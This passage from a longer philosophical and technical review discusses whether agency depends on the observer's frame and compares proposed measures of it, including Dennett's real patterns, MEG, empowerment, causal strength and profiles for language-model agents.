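A later paper, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), explains what makes a pattern real. Dennett printed several pictures of 900 dots each, using a program that alternates blocks of ten black and ten white dots and then adds random errors. A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

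If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code can specify the exceptions in about 73 bits, and the description of the blocks adds little to this. If one dot in four is wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits. If half the dots are wrong, they take all 900 bits and the description saves nothing. A real pattern can therefore fade gradually to nothing as errors increase. Ignoring the short description of the blocks, the saving per dot is 1 − *h*(*e*), the same function of the error rate as the light machine's control over the light.

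Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Movement isn't part of the rule, but under it a five-cell shape called a glider travels across the grid. A programmer could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar shapes, and have it play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would cover about ten trillion cells.

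An observer can predict this machine's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for a good chess move. The second method takes only a moment, but it can fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine. The cells will do the same thing whichever method the observer uses, and the second method works only because of how they are arranged.

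Dennett calls his position "mild realism". It falls between the views of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs have to exist as structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who held that the patterns we describe as beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. On Dennett's view, the observer chooses which patterns to look for, but that choice doesn't determine which patterns exist.

### Four choices

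In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to each condition for agency. They arrange the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system does not determine.

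For the *boundary*, they use an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick can use it in a way that makes it part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a program uses a neural network to process what it observes, one can count the whole network as part of the agent, or only its last few layers. The best policy for the agent may depend on which boundary is chosen.

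The *source of action* seems clear when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, because the energy comes from the ball and its operator. In less obvious cases, an observer has to list the relevant variables and work out which influence which. As *Discovering agents* acknowledges, a system may be an agent relative to one list of variables but not another.

To show that a *goal* also depends on a choice, Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C. One could say that this is its goal. A related result comes from research on inferring goals from behaviour, where a *reward function* assigns a value to each outcome. If every outcome is worth zero, all actions are equally good, so this reward function is consistent with anything a system might do. Ruling it out requires a further principle, such as a preference for goals that make the behaviour easier to explain.

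Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, so it adapts in one sense. But it always responds to the same reading in the same way, so in another sense it doesn't adapt.

Two frames can therefore give opposite verdicts on one working thermostat:

| | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Around the sensor and switch | Around the sensor and switch |
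| Source of action | The variables are the room's temperature, the reading and the switch, so the thermostat initiates the heating | The variables include the household's choice of target, so the household initiates the heating |
| Goal | Any state that the system restores after a disturbance | Only a state that helps the system to persist |
| Adaptation | Any change in output | Only a change in the rule |
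| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

A system has to meet all four conditions to count as an agent, so one different choice can change the result. Someone who accepts everything in the first column except its definition of adaptation must conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they provide neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. The four choices differ more than their argument suggests. Choosing a boundary, for example, may only mean choosing which system to talk about. A thermostat might weigh 200 grams alone and 20 kilograms with its heater, but that doesn't make mass relative to an observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

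The choice about adaptation seems to come from an ambiguity in the word "adapt". Two people who define it differently can agree about everything the thermostat has done and will do, and under either definition, whether the thermostat adapts has a definite answer. The condition about goals is the strongest part of the argument, because several goals can remain possible even with an exact definition of "goal" and a complete record of behaviour.

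A choice also need not be arbitrary just because an observer has to make it. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they leave open which principles should guide those choices, and suggest that one might be Dennett's standard of usefulness for prediction and explanation.

### The observer's model and the system's own dynamics

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to separate what an observer ascribes to a system from what the system does by itself. They begin with objections to two theories. Good regulator theory holds that successful regulators model what they regulate. The *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes agents as minimising variational free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly a model accounts for what the agent senses.

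Horibe and Suzuki object that both theories apply too easily. An observer can describe even Watt's governor as inferring the engine's speed from a model, although the model may exist only in the description. Their counterexample to good regulator theory is a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple cart whose sensors connect directly to its motors. A light sensor on each side drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the sensor nearer a lamp makes the far wheel turn faster and the cart turns towards the lamp. The cart seems to seek the light, but on their view it contains no model of the lamp. They recognise that the theorem of Virgo and colleagues relates such descriptions precisely to a system's internal states. However, the theorem assumes a successful regulator and doesn't explain how one comes about.

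They replace the model with a loop of two processes. In *internal coarse-graining*, the system's own interactions reduce many microscopic details to a few variables. In *downward causation*, these variables limit what the microscopic parts do, without any new physical force. In a swimming bacterium, for example, many chemical reactions affect the level of one signalling protein, and that level controls the flagellum.

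The loop also lets a system anticipate changes. When the gut bacterium *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down the genes it uses to breathe oxygen, because warmth usually means oxygen is about to run out. When bacteria evolved in conditions that reversed this correlation, the link between warmth and turning down these genes weakened. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the link belongs to the organisation of the bacterium and is not simply a consequence of physical law.

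Horibe and Suzuki then define two gaps. The *internal gap* is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that occurs. For example, sugar normally attracts a bacterium, but a high enough concentration harms it, and the bacterium then swims away. The gap can persist when regulation fails. A person with an anxiety disorder may go on expecting threats that never come, which they see as agency that functions badly. They can therefore count a system as an agent even if it regulates poorly.

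The *external gap* is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them. It is supposed to distinguish systems that generate their own constraints from systems that a designer has built to meet an objective. The resulting verdicts are as follows:

| System | Compresses its own states | Compressed states constrain its parts | Self-generated gap | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
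| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Watt's governor | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximally |

Horibe and Suzuki offer a conceptual classification without an experiment or proof to support it. Some of their judgements also seem to depend on the chosen frame. They say that because the governor's parts are directly coupled, it doesn't compress information. Yet the angle of its arms is a single quantity that summarises the movement of an enormous number of atoms and controls the valve. Someone could reasonably call that compression, just as Bechtel called the angle a representation.

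If the external gap were only a failure of prediction, a bacterium would lose its agency as soon as biologists understood it completely. Horibe and Suzuki avoid this by saying that even a perfect match between model and system would not settle whether the system is an agent, because the significance of the match depends on how the system's dynamics arose. But then agency depends on the system's origin rather than on the gap. If chemists assembled an exact copy of a pond bacterium from a specification, the copy and the original would respond identically to everything, but only the original would have an organisation that no designer had imposed.

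Horibe and Suzuki also accept that the information-theoretic measures one might use to detect the loop are external evaluations. Their account gives reasons to examine a system's internal organisation and history as well as its behaviour, but no way to do so without relying on an observer's choices.

### Map and territory

A participant in an online discussion of why agency confuses people made a more sweeping argument. Agency presupposes an agent, a separate entity that can act. But nobody observes this separation. People divide the world up in order to think about it, so the line between an agent and its surroundings is part of their description and not part of the world itself. Anyone who looks for agency independently of every description will therefore fail to find it.

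Another participant replied that the argument would abolish all differences between things, and pointed to measurable gaps, such as the weak bonds between a chair and the floor. The first participant then qualified the claim, saying that people should model the world as if separation existed before anyone drew a line, because this leads to more accurate predictions. However, the participant added, nobody can check whether the separation exists apart from all models, because any check would also use a model.

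In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) argued that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and a similar dispute followed. Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that the same is true of whether anything "is" anything. Another commenter, dxu, objected that limits on what we can know don't limit what exists, so the sky could still have a colour even if nobody could ever be certain that it was blue. Worley answered that how people sort the world into agents and other things depends on what they need the categories for.

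If the general argument succeeds, it applies equally to rocks, electrons and temperature, and agency is no more observer-dependent than they are. The qualification about prediction is more useful for understanding agency. If drawing a boundary around the thermostat gives better predictions than drawing one through the carpet, the difference is due to something about the room, regardless of who draws the boundary.

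### Exact within a frame

A quantity can depend on the frame of reference and still be exact and objective. Suppose a train travels at 100 km/h while one passenger sits and another walks towards the back at 5 km/h. The walker is faster than the seated passenger relative to the train, at 5 km/h against zero, but slower relative to the ground, at 95 km/h against 100.

Comparisons of agency can reverse in a similar way. Suppose a light and a fan are each equally likely to be on or off, independently of each other. One machine always turns the light off and ignores the fan. Another acts on both, and each independently ends up off 90% of the time. The first machine removes 1 bit of entropy from the light, and the second removes 0.53. If the observer measures the light and the fan together, the first machine still removes 1 bit, but the second removes 1.06. Which machine has more control depends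 on which controlled system the observer chooses, but that choice determines the answer.

The comparison with velocity has limits. Anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one set of speeds into the other, and the walker moves 5 km/h relative to the seated passenger in both frames. The two sets of scores for the machines cannot be converted this way, because the scores for the light contain no information about the fan. Without a mathematical definition of a frame, nobody can say whether any fact about agency stays the same in every frame.

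Even if agency depends on a frame, there can still be a line between agents and other systems. Abel and colleagues treat agency as yes-or-no once a frame is fixed, though they leave room for an account in which it comes in degrees. The dispute over whether agency comes in degrees can therefore recur within each frame.

Dennett gives a reason to think that the observer's freedom varies. A simple thermostat has perhaps half a dozen states that might be called beliefs, and none of them is specifically about heat. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines that engineers add a camera that recognises shivering people, a microphone through which someone can tell the device that it is cold, and enough geographical information to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also let the device choose its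 fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer.

With each addition, there are fewer other settings in which the device would work. Eventually, only one interpretation of its states fits in practice, although others remain possible in principle. An observer can plausibly describe the original thermostat in many ways, the enriched one in far fewer, and a person in very few.

### Better and worse descriptions

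A frame need not be arbitrary if some descriptions are better than others on grounds that don't already assume agency. Length and accuracy are obvious candidates, since one can compare them without using the word "agent". For the broken thermostat, "it wants to set the room to 20 °C" adds no predictions to "it always sets the room to 20 °C", so the goal is unnecessary, like the lectern's beliefs.

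In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a more demanding test, which is whether attributing a goal to a system unifies facts that a mechanical explanation would leave separate. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and a single physiological mechanism is unlikely to cover all of this behaviour and nothing else. "It wants food" therefore unifies the behaviour in a way that a mechanical explanation would not. A thermostat does badly on this test because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

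To make the test more precise, suppose that each device affecting a house's temperature takes 60 bits to describe mechanically. A goal-based description takes 150 bits to state that the house keeps itself at 20 °C, plus 10 bits per device to specify what each can do. With a single heater, the mechanical description is shorter, at 60 bits against 160. With three devices, both descriptions take 180 bits. With ten devices, including blinds, fans and a program that telephones a repair service, the goal-based description takes 250 bits and the mechanical one takes 600. If both predict equally well, describing the house by its goal saves 350 bits.

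The length of a description depends on the language, so an element of choice remains. A language with a short word for "thermostat" would favour different descriptions from one without it. However, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of a few hundred bits could reverse the verdict on the house, but it would not matter where a description in terms of goals saves millions of bits, as it might for a person over a lifetime.

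Millhouse (2021) would also count the length of the interpretation, meaning the program that translates a system's physical states into the pattern. Otherwise, someone could find agents anywhere, for example by pairing each successive state of a rock with a position in a chess game and claiming that the rock was playing chess. Counting the length rules this out because the list of pairs would have to contain the whole game, so the interpretation would be as long as what it was supposed to explain.

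These tests rule out many descriptions but do not always leave just one. The philosopher of science James McAllister points out that data contain many patterns, and asks how anyone could tell which of them are evidence of something in the world. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a picture like his. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in those errors, so Brown makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate much more. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real.

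We can sometimes choose between the two descriptions by comparing their total lengths. In a picture of 900 dots, listing the exceptions takes about 826 bits if Jones is wrong about one dot in three, and about 258 bits if Brown is wrong about one in twenty. Brown's description is then shorter overall as long as his rule takes no more than about 570 bits more to state than Jones's. With ten times as many dots and the same error rates, that limit rises to about 5,700 bits. But this comparison ignores the effort of calculation, and someone who has to place bets quickly may still do better with Jones's pattern, in which case the best description depends on what it is for.

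The brevity of a description is an especially weak guide to a system's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that it cannot reveal what an irrational agent wants. A thermostat can be described as wanting the room at 20 °C and choosing its actions well, or as wanting any temperature except 20 °C and always choosing the worst action for that purpose. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and are nearly the same length. Dennett excludes the second by assuming that the system is rational, so his stance relies on a principle that prediction alone doesn't supply.

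Predicting new situations is a stricter test of a description than summarising old ones. On a very cold night, "it keeps the room at 20 °C" and "it leaves the heater on" may fit a heating system equally well, but only the first correctly predicts what will happen on a warm afternoon. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in a comment on jbkjr's essay that the intentional stance's success in predicting a system's behaviour so far does not explain why it should keep succeeding in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr replied that one can also require a description to succeed in new circumstances, but agreed that this needs further assumptions about the system's internal workings.

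## Whether one number can measure agency

If the intentional stance predicts some systems better than others, we should be able to measure how much better. Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this idea into a formula in 2018. Other measures include how much a system can influence its surroundings and how far its actions originate inside it.

### The probability of being an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description gives a response to each input. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

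P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and *D* is its probability under the device descriptions. The formula treats the two kinds of description as equally likely beforehand and allows no third kind.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible devices. Described as an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons. Both kinds of description allow for errors.

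The table gives the *surprise* of each behaviour, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Lower surprise means a better prediction. The unit is the *nat*, equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Behaviour | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
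| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a weakness of having only two options. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would give a surprise of 138.6 nats, lower than under either description. The formula still gives "device" a probability of 92%, because it only compares the two descriptions with each other.

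The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. The surprise was 92.1 nats under agent descriptions with a single fixed goal and 64.5 nats under device descriptions, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the surprise under the agent descriptions fell to 30.3 nats, and the triangle looked like an agent.

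Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. They contrast it with one of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo. This network can play well without searching ahead and, like a chess program, is much easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism.

### Confidence and amount

A probability of 0.99 looks like a high degree of agency, but it is a high degree of confidence. Suppose an agent model predicts that a system will take its preferred action with probability 0.9, and a device model gives that action a probability of 0.5. The system takes the action in 9 steps out of 10. Each hit multiplies the odds in favour of "agent" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the one miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Starting from even odds, the result is

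1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40 to 1

which is a probability of about 0.975. If the system carries on in the same way and reaches 18 hits in 20 steps, the odds rise to about 1,570 to 1 and the probability to 0.999. But the system hasn't changed. The agent model's advantage is 0.53 bits per step in both cases, and only the number of steps has grown.

With enough observations, we can be more confident that a weaker system is an agent than that a stronger one is. Suppose a second system takes its preferred action only 6 times in 10, and the agent model for it predicts exactly that rate. Its advantage over the device model is 0.029 bits per step, about an eighteenth of the first system's. But after 1,000 steps, the odds that the second system is an agent are more than 500 million to 1.

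On the grid, too, the less efficient journey gave more evidence of a goal. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. The odds in favour of "agent" were about 98,000 to 1 for this journey, but only about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon.

Dividing the evidence by the number of steps removes this effect, but the result still compares two models. If the device model also gave the preferred action a probability of 0.9, the advantage would be zero, as it is for a thermostat, however reliably the system reached its goal.

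### Predictability from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random behaviour as the alternative instead of a device. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing that comes from assuming the system pursues a particular goal:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln q(d|s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. Each decision *d* has *n* options, and *s* is the information available at the time. E is the average over what the system actually does, and *q* is a model of how something with the goal would behave. Each level of success has one such model, which is as random as that level allows. The measure uses whichever model best predicts the system's behavior, so it can also detect when a system pursues a goal incompetently.

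In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69 nats. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. The light machine reduces the light's entropy by the same amounts when its sensor errs one time in five and when it never errs, respectively.

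MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change when someone rescales the values of the outcomes, and that it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. It is also zero for a system that chooses entirely at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs towards it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

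They tested the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where a program must cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 nats for the goal of reaching the far corner. A policy that acted at random one time in ten scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. The first drop is steep, probably because dangerous errors are rare in the model, whereas this policy made errors just as often next to the cliff as anywhere else.

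In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to a region that extended two, three or four squares along each edge from the corner. The best policies for these three versions scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats respectively. Each policy was optimal for its own goal, so the differences do not reflect competence. Success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. For example, if three of four options are equally good, a system that always picks a good one scores only 0.29 nats, compared with 1.39 if only one is good.

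When the goal was unknown, MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The scores then stayed between 32 and 36 nats for all four sizes. The policies went to the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted them better. Such a search can miss the best explanation, so its result is only a lower bound.

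The problem of confidence and amount returns here, because MEG scores for separate decisions add up. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 19 nats over 100 decisions, while a perfect mouse scores 7 nats over 10. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and observe that a larger decision problem can provide more of it. Dividing by the maximum possible score ranks the mice correctly, at 28% and 100%.

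A single score for agency still depends on what the observer records. Any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goals by the text it produces. A system may also get a low score because nobody recorded what it was aiming at.

MEG grew out of the test in *Discovering agents*, which gives only a yes-or-no answer. That test requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse passes or fails depending on whether anyone has done so. MEG doesn't need these labels, but it describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

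### Influence on the outcome

*Empowerment* measures how much difference a system's actions could make, whatever it actually does. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It treats a sequence of actions *A* as a message and the later state of the surroundings *Y* as what arrives at the other end:

Empowerment = max I(A;Y)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If a system can choose whether to press a button that reliably toggles a light, and the light's current state is known, its empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment is lower if the wiring is loose and zero if the button is disconnected.

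Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, tests empowerment on two systems that should score zero. The first changes over time but has only one available action, and its empowerment is 0 bits at one, two and three steps. In the second, an external timetable determines what happens next, and the system's own actions have no effect. Its empowerment is also 0 if the observer correctly models the timetable as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if the observer mistakes the timetable for the system's action. The formula cannot detect this mistake because it takes the list of actions as given.

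Tsiokos also simulates a system that moves left or right around a ring. As its skill improves and its moves go wrong less often, its median empowerment over two steps rises from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. In another comparison, he makes the effect of a move depend on when the system makes it, so that going right and then left can end in a different place from going left and then right. Empowerment over one step is 1.05 bits whether or not the order matters. Over two steps, it is 1.66 bits if the order matters and 1.12 if it doesn't. Whether the two systems are equally empowered therefore depends on the number of steps over which empowerment is measured.

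Empowerment doesn't measure whether a system uses its influence for anything. Tsiokos accepts that an agent can have high empowerment and still be "aimless". The light machine has 1 bit of empowerment even when its sensor readings are random and it has no control over the light, because the button still works.

### Actions caused from within

A third approach traces an action back to its causes. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) apply it to "animats", simulated creatures that move left and right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each has a brain of up to eight elements that are either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between. The brains are small enough for researchers to calculate the causes of every movement.

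The strength of a cause is, in simplified form,

α = min log₂ [ p(x|y) / p_cut(x|y) ]

where *y* is the state of the motors and *x* an earlier state of some sensors and hidden elements. The numerator is the probability of *x* given *y*. The denominator is the same probability after someone has cut the connections between parts of *x* and *y*, and the minimum is over the possible cuts. A cause is therefore strong if the action reveals a lot about it that is lost however one divides the two. The actual cause is the set of elements with the highest strength.

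In one movement to the right, a sensor and a hidden element together caused the left motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden elements caused the right motor to switch on, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and caused the combined state of the motors, with a strength of another 0.415 bits. If each element gets an equal share of the causes it belongs to, the hidden elements account for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, so slightly more than half of the movement came from within the system.

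Juel and colleagues evolved animats for 30,000 generations under three conditions, with 50 separate populations in each. In the baseline condition, the animats had two sensors and had to distinguish blocks of two sizes, and 49 populations reached 80% success. Eleven populations reached that level when the animats did the same task with one sensor, and 48 did when the animats had two sensors but four sizes of block to distinguish.

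The animats with one sensor needed more memory to make up for the missing information, and hidden elements accounted for a larger share of their actions than in the baseline condition. One would expect this result from a measure of inner causation. In the harder task, hidden elements had less causal strength than in the baseline condition when Juel and colleagues looked only at the immediate causes of a movement, but more when they also traced the causes of those causes, up to 15 steps back. Two versions of the same measure can therefore rank animats differently by how much they act from within.

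### Fixed and changing rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes by how they turn an input *I* into a response *R*. Ignoring random noise, the classes are:

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) | The system passes the input on, at most scaled up or down |
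| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] | The system transforms the input, possibly using memory, but always by the same rule *T* |
| III | R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)], with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)) | The system's own responses change the rule |

They propose that only a Class III system can be an agent, and stress that being in this class is not enough. The hierarchy can therefore rule out agency but cannot establish it, and it does not measure how much agency a system has.

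To illustrate it, they simulated a thermostat, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each a signal that oscillated faster and faster. The thermostat's sensitivity was constant and the plain memristor's soon became constant, but the third device's kept changing.

The simulated thermostat is unusual because an external clock switches it between two settings regardless of its input. A real thermostat switches in response to the temperature. It also loses information, since "heater on" is consistent with a room at 12 °C or 18 °C, and between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C its response depends on its previous state. A real thermostat therefore belongs in Class II by these criteria. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats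 in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang control" to mean switching fully on or off.

The line between Classes II and III is as unclear as the line between Eslami and Yu's first two levels, because the equations that adjust the adaptive memristor's sensitivity never change.

The hierarchy also gives very different results from the measures based on goals. After training, AlphaGo's network responds to every position by a fixed rule, so it falls below Class III and doesn't count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues use the same network as an example of a system that is very natural to describe as an agent.

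### Four devices

Four simple devices help show why the measures disagree. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and a thermostat with a single threshold always measures the temperature correctly and switches the heater on or off accordingly. The second device, the reset machine, could push its light switch either way but always pushes it to "off". The third is a huge pump that keeps a thousand hectares of farmland from flooding and has only one possible response, because it has no off switch. The fourth is a heating timer whose internal clock turns the heater on and off for equal periods, whatever the temperature.

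| Measure | Thermostat | Reset machine | Pump | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "agent" | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | 0.5 | Low |
| MEG per decision | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment over one step | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Causal strength behind the action | 1 bit, from the sensor | 0 | 0 | 1 bit, from within |

The goals here are a room at the target temperature for the thermostat and the timer, a dark room for the reset machine, and dry land for the pump. The thermostat and the reset machine each get a probability of about one half because a rule describes them about as briefly as a goal does. For the pump, both kinds of description predict its only response with certainty, so observing it doesn't change the probability. The timer's rule predicts its behaviour perfectly, while the temperature goal predicts it no better than chance.

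The thermostat and the timer have the same empowerment, since each can turn a heater on or off. MEG ranks the thermostat higher because it heats the room when the room is cold. A measure of inner causation ranks the timer higher because nothing outside the timer influences when it acts. Each result is correct for the property being measured. Empowerment tracks a system's influence, MEG and the probability of "agent" track how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, and the causal measure tracks where its actions come from.

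The measures disagree in a similar way about the reset machine. It always makes the best push, so it has the highest possible MEG. But it makes the same push whatever happened before, so nothing about any earlier state can be inferred from the push, and the push has no cause in Juel and colleagues' sense. Even if the wiring is reversed so that every push is wrong, the machine's MEG for the goal of a dark room is still 1 bit.

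The pump scores zero on three measures even though switching it off would flood a district. The pump can only run, so that influence belongs to whoever could cut its electricity. If someone added an off switch and a controller, the new system would have 1 bit of empowerment over whether the land floods. A controller for a garden pond would have the same amount, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes a system can choose between, not on how large they are.

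### What a scale requires

A scale that gives every system a single degree of agency would need a meaningful zero, a unit, and a ranking of systems that people have reason to accept.

Several measures have a meaningful zero, but the zeros mean different things. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) sets out requirements for a measure of *autopoiesis*, a system's production of itself. The value should never be negative, should rise as the system produces more of its own information, and should be zero if the environment produces all of that information. By this standard, the idealised thermostat should score zero, because the temperature determines everything it does, yet it has 1 bit of empowerment. A system's MEG may be low only because the observer recorded the wrong variables.

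Empowerment and MEG are both measured in bits, a precise unit, but they are different quantities. Torque and energy are also different quantities, though both can be expressed in newton metres. A unit of agency would also need equal differences on the scale to represent equal differences in agency. The light machine's scores of 3% and 20% for the same performance show how hard this is to achieve.

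The most serious problem is that different measures of agency rank systems in different orders, even when the systems are as simple as a thermostat and a timer. Mercury and alcohol expand by different amounts, but thermometers using either liquid put two baths in the same order of temperature, which is a good reason to think they measure one property. Someone could define agency as empowerment, for example. That would make the scale exact, but it wouldn't explain why the other two properties have nothing to do with agency.

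Robotics has a similar problem with autonomy. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) distinguishes measures that only rank robots from measures on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, like the kelvin scale. It proposes reporting both a level, which is a rank, and a degree, which is on a ratio scale. It also describes an earlier method that averages how far a robot automates five steps of problem-solving: defining the problem, exploring possible solutions, selecting one, carrying it out and verifying the result.

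Averages like this are meaningful only if the numbers being averaged are more than ranks. Suppose one robot is "low" at exploring and "high" at selecting, while another is "medium" at both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 4, the first robot averages 2.5 and the second averages 2. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, the first still averages 2.5 but the second averages 3. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the right order, so the ranks alone can't determine which robot is more autonomous.

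*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reviews other methods, including one from 2015 that measures several dimensions separately and combines them into a single score. It finds that none of the existing methods measures autonomy by observing systems in ordinary use. Such observations would help measure each dimension, but someone would still have to decide how to combine them.

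### A profile instead of a number

The alternative is to report several numbers without combining them, as Tsiokos does for his simulated system. He measures its empowerment, counts the states from which it can keep itself going, and measures how unstable it is when described only in broad terms. Lower instability makes it more like a lasting object. He made the three measures "deliberately orthogonal", meaning that a system can do well on one and badly on another.

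Two versions of the system can each keep going from 64 states. The version whose repairs always work has more influence than the one whose repairs sometimes fail (an empowerment of 1.66 bits against 1.56), but it is less stable (an instability of 0.33 against 0). If we combine these measures into one score by subtracting *w* times the instability from the empowerment, the first version scores higher only when *w* is below about 0.31, and the simulation doesn't determine *w*.

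Parts of a profile can also mislead when read alone. A third version of the system, which cannot repair itself, has the best possible instability score, 0, but there is no state from which it can reliably keep going.

A profile still allows some comparisons. If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it is more of an agent whatever the weights, as long as everyone accepts the dimensions. Otherwise, the profile gives no overall ranking of the two. Adding dimensions leaves fewer pairs that can be ranked. If the dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two randomly chosen systems would lead on every dimension in a quarter of cases with three dimensions, but in only one case in 128 with eight, the number of criteria in Potter and Mitchell's list. Real dimensions are probably related, so more comparisons should be possible. For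 example, a person outscores a bacterium on many of them.

Agency could still come in degrees. A system could have more or less influence, or more or less inner causation, and each could fade gradually to zero. But anyone who calls a thermostat "almost no agent" would need to specify which dimension they mean, because an accurate thermostat gets the maximum score on MEG.

### Measuring the agency of language models

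In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph propose a three-dimensional profile for AI systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking a person. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. Boddy and Joseph chose these dimensions because they appear most often in the literature, but don't claim that three are enough.

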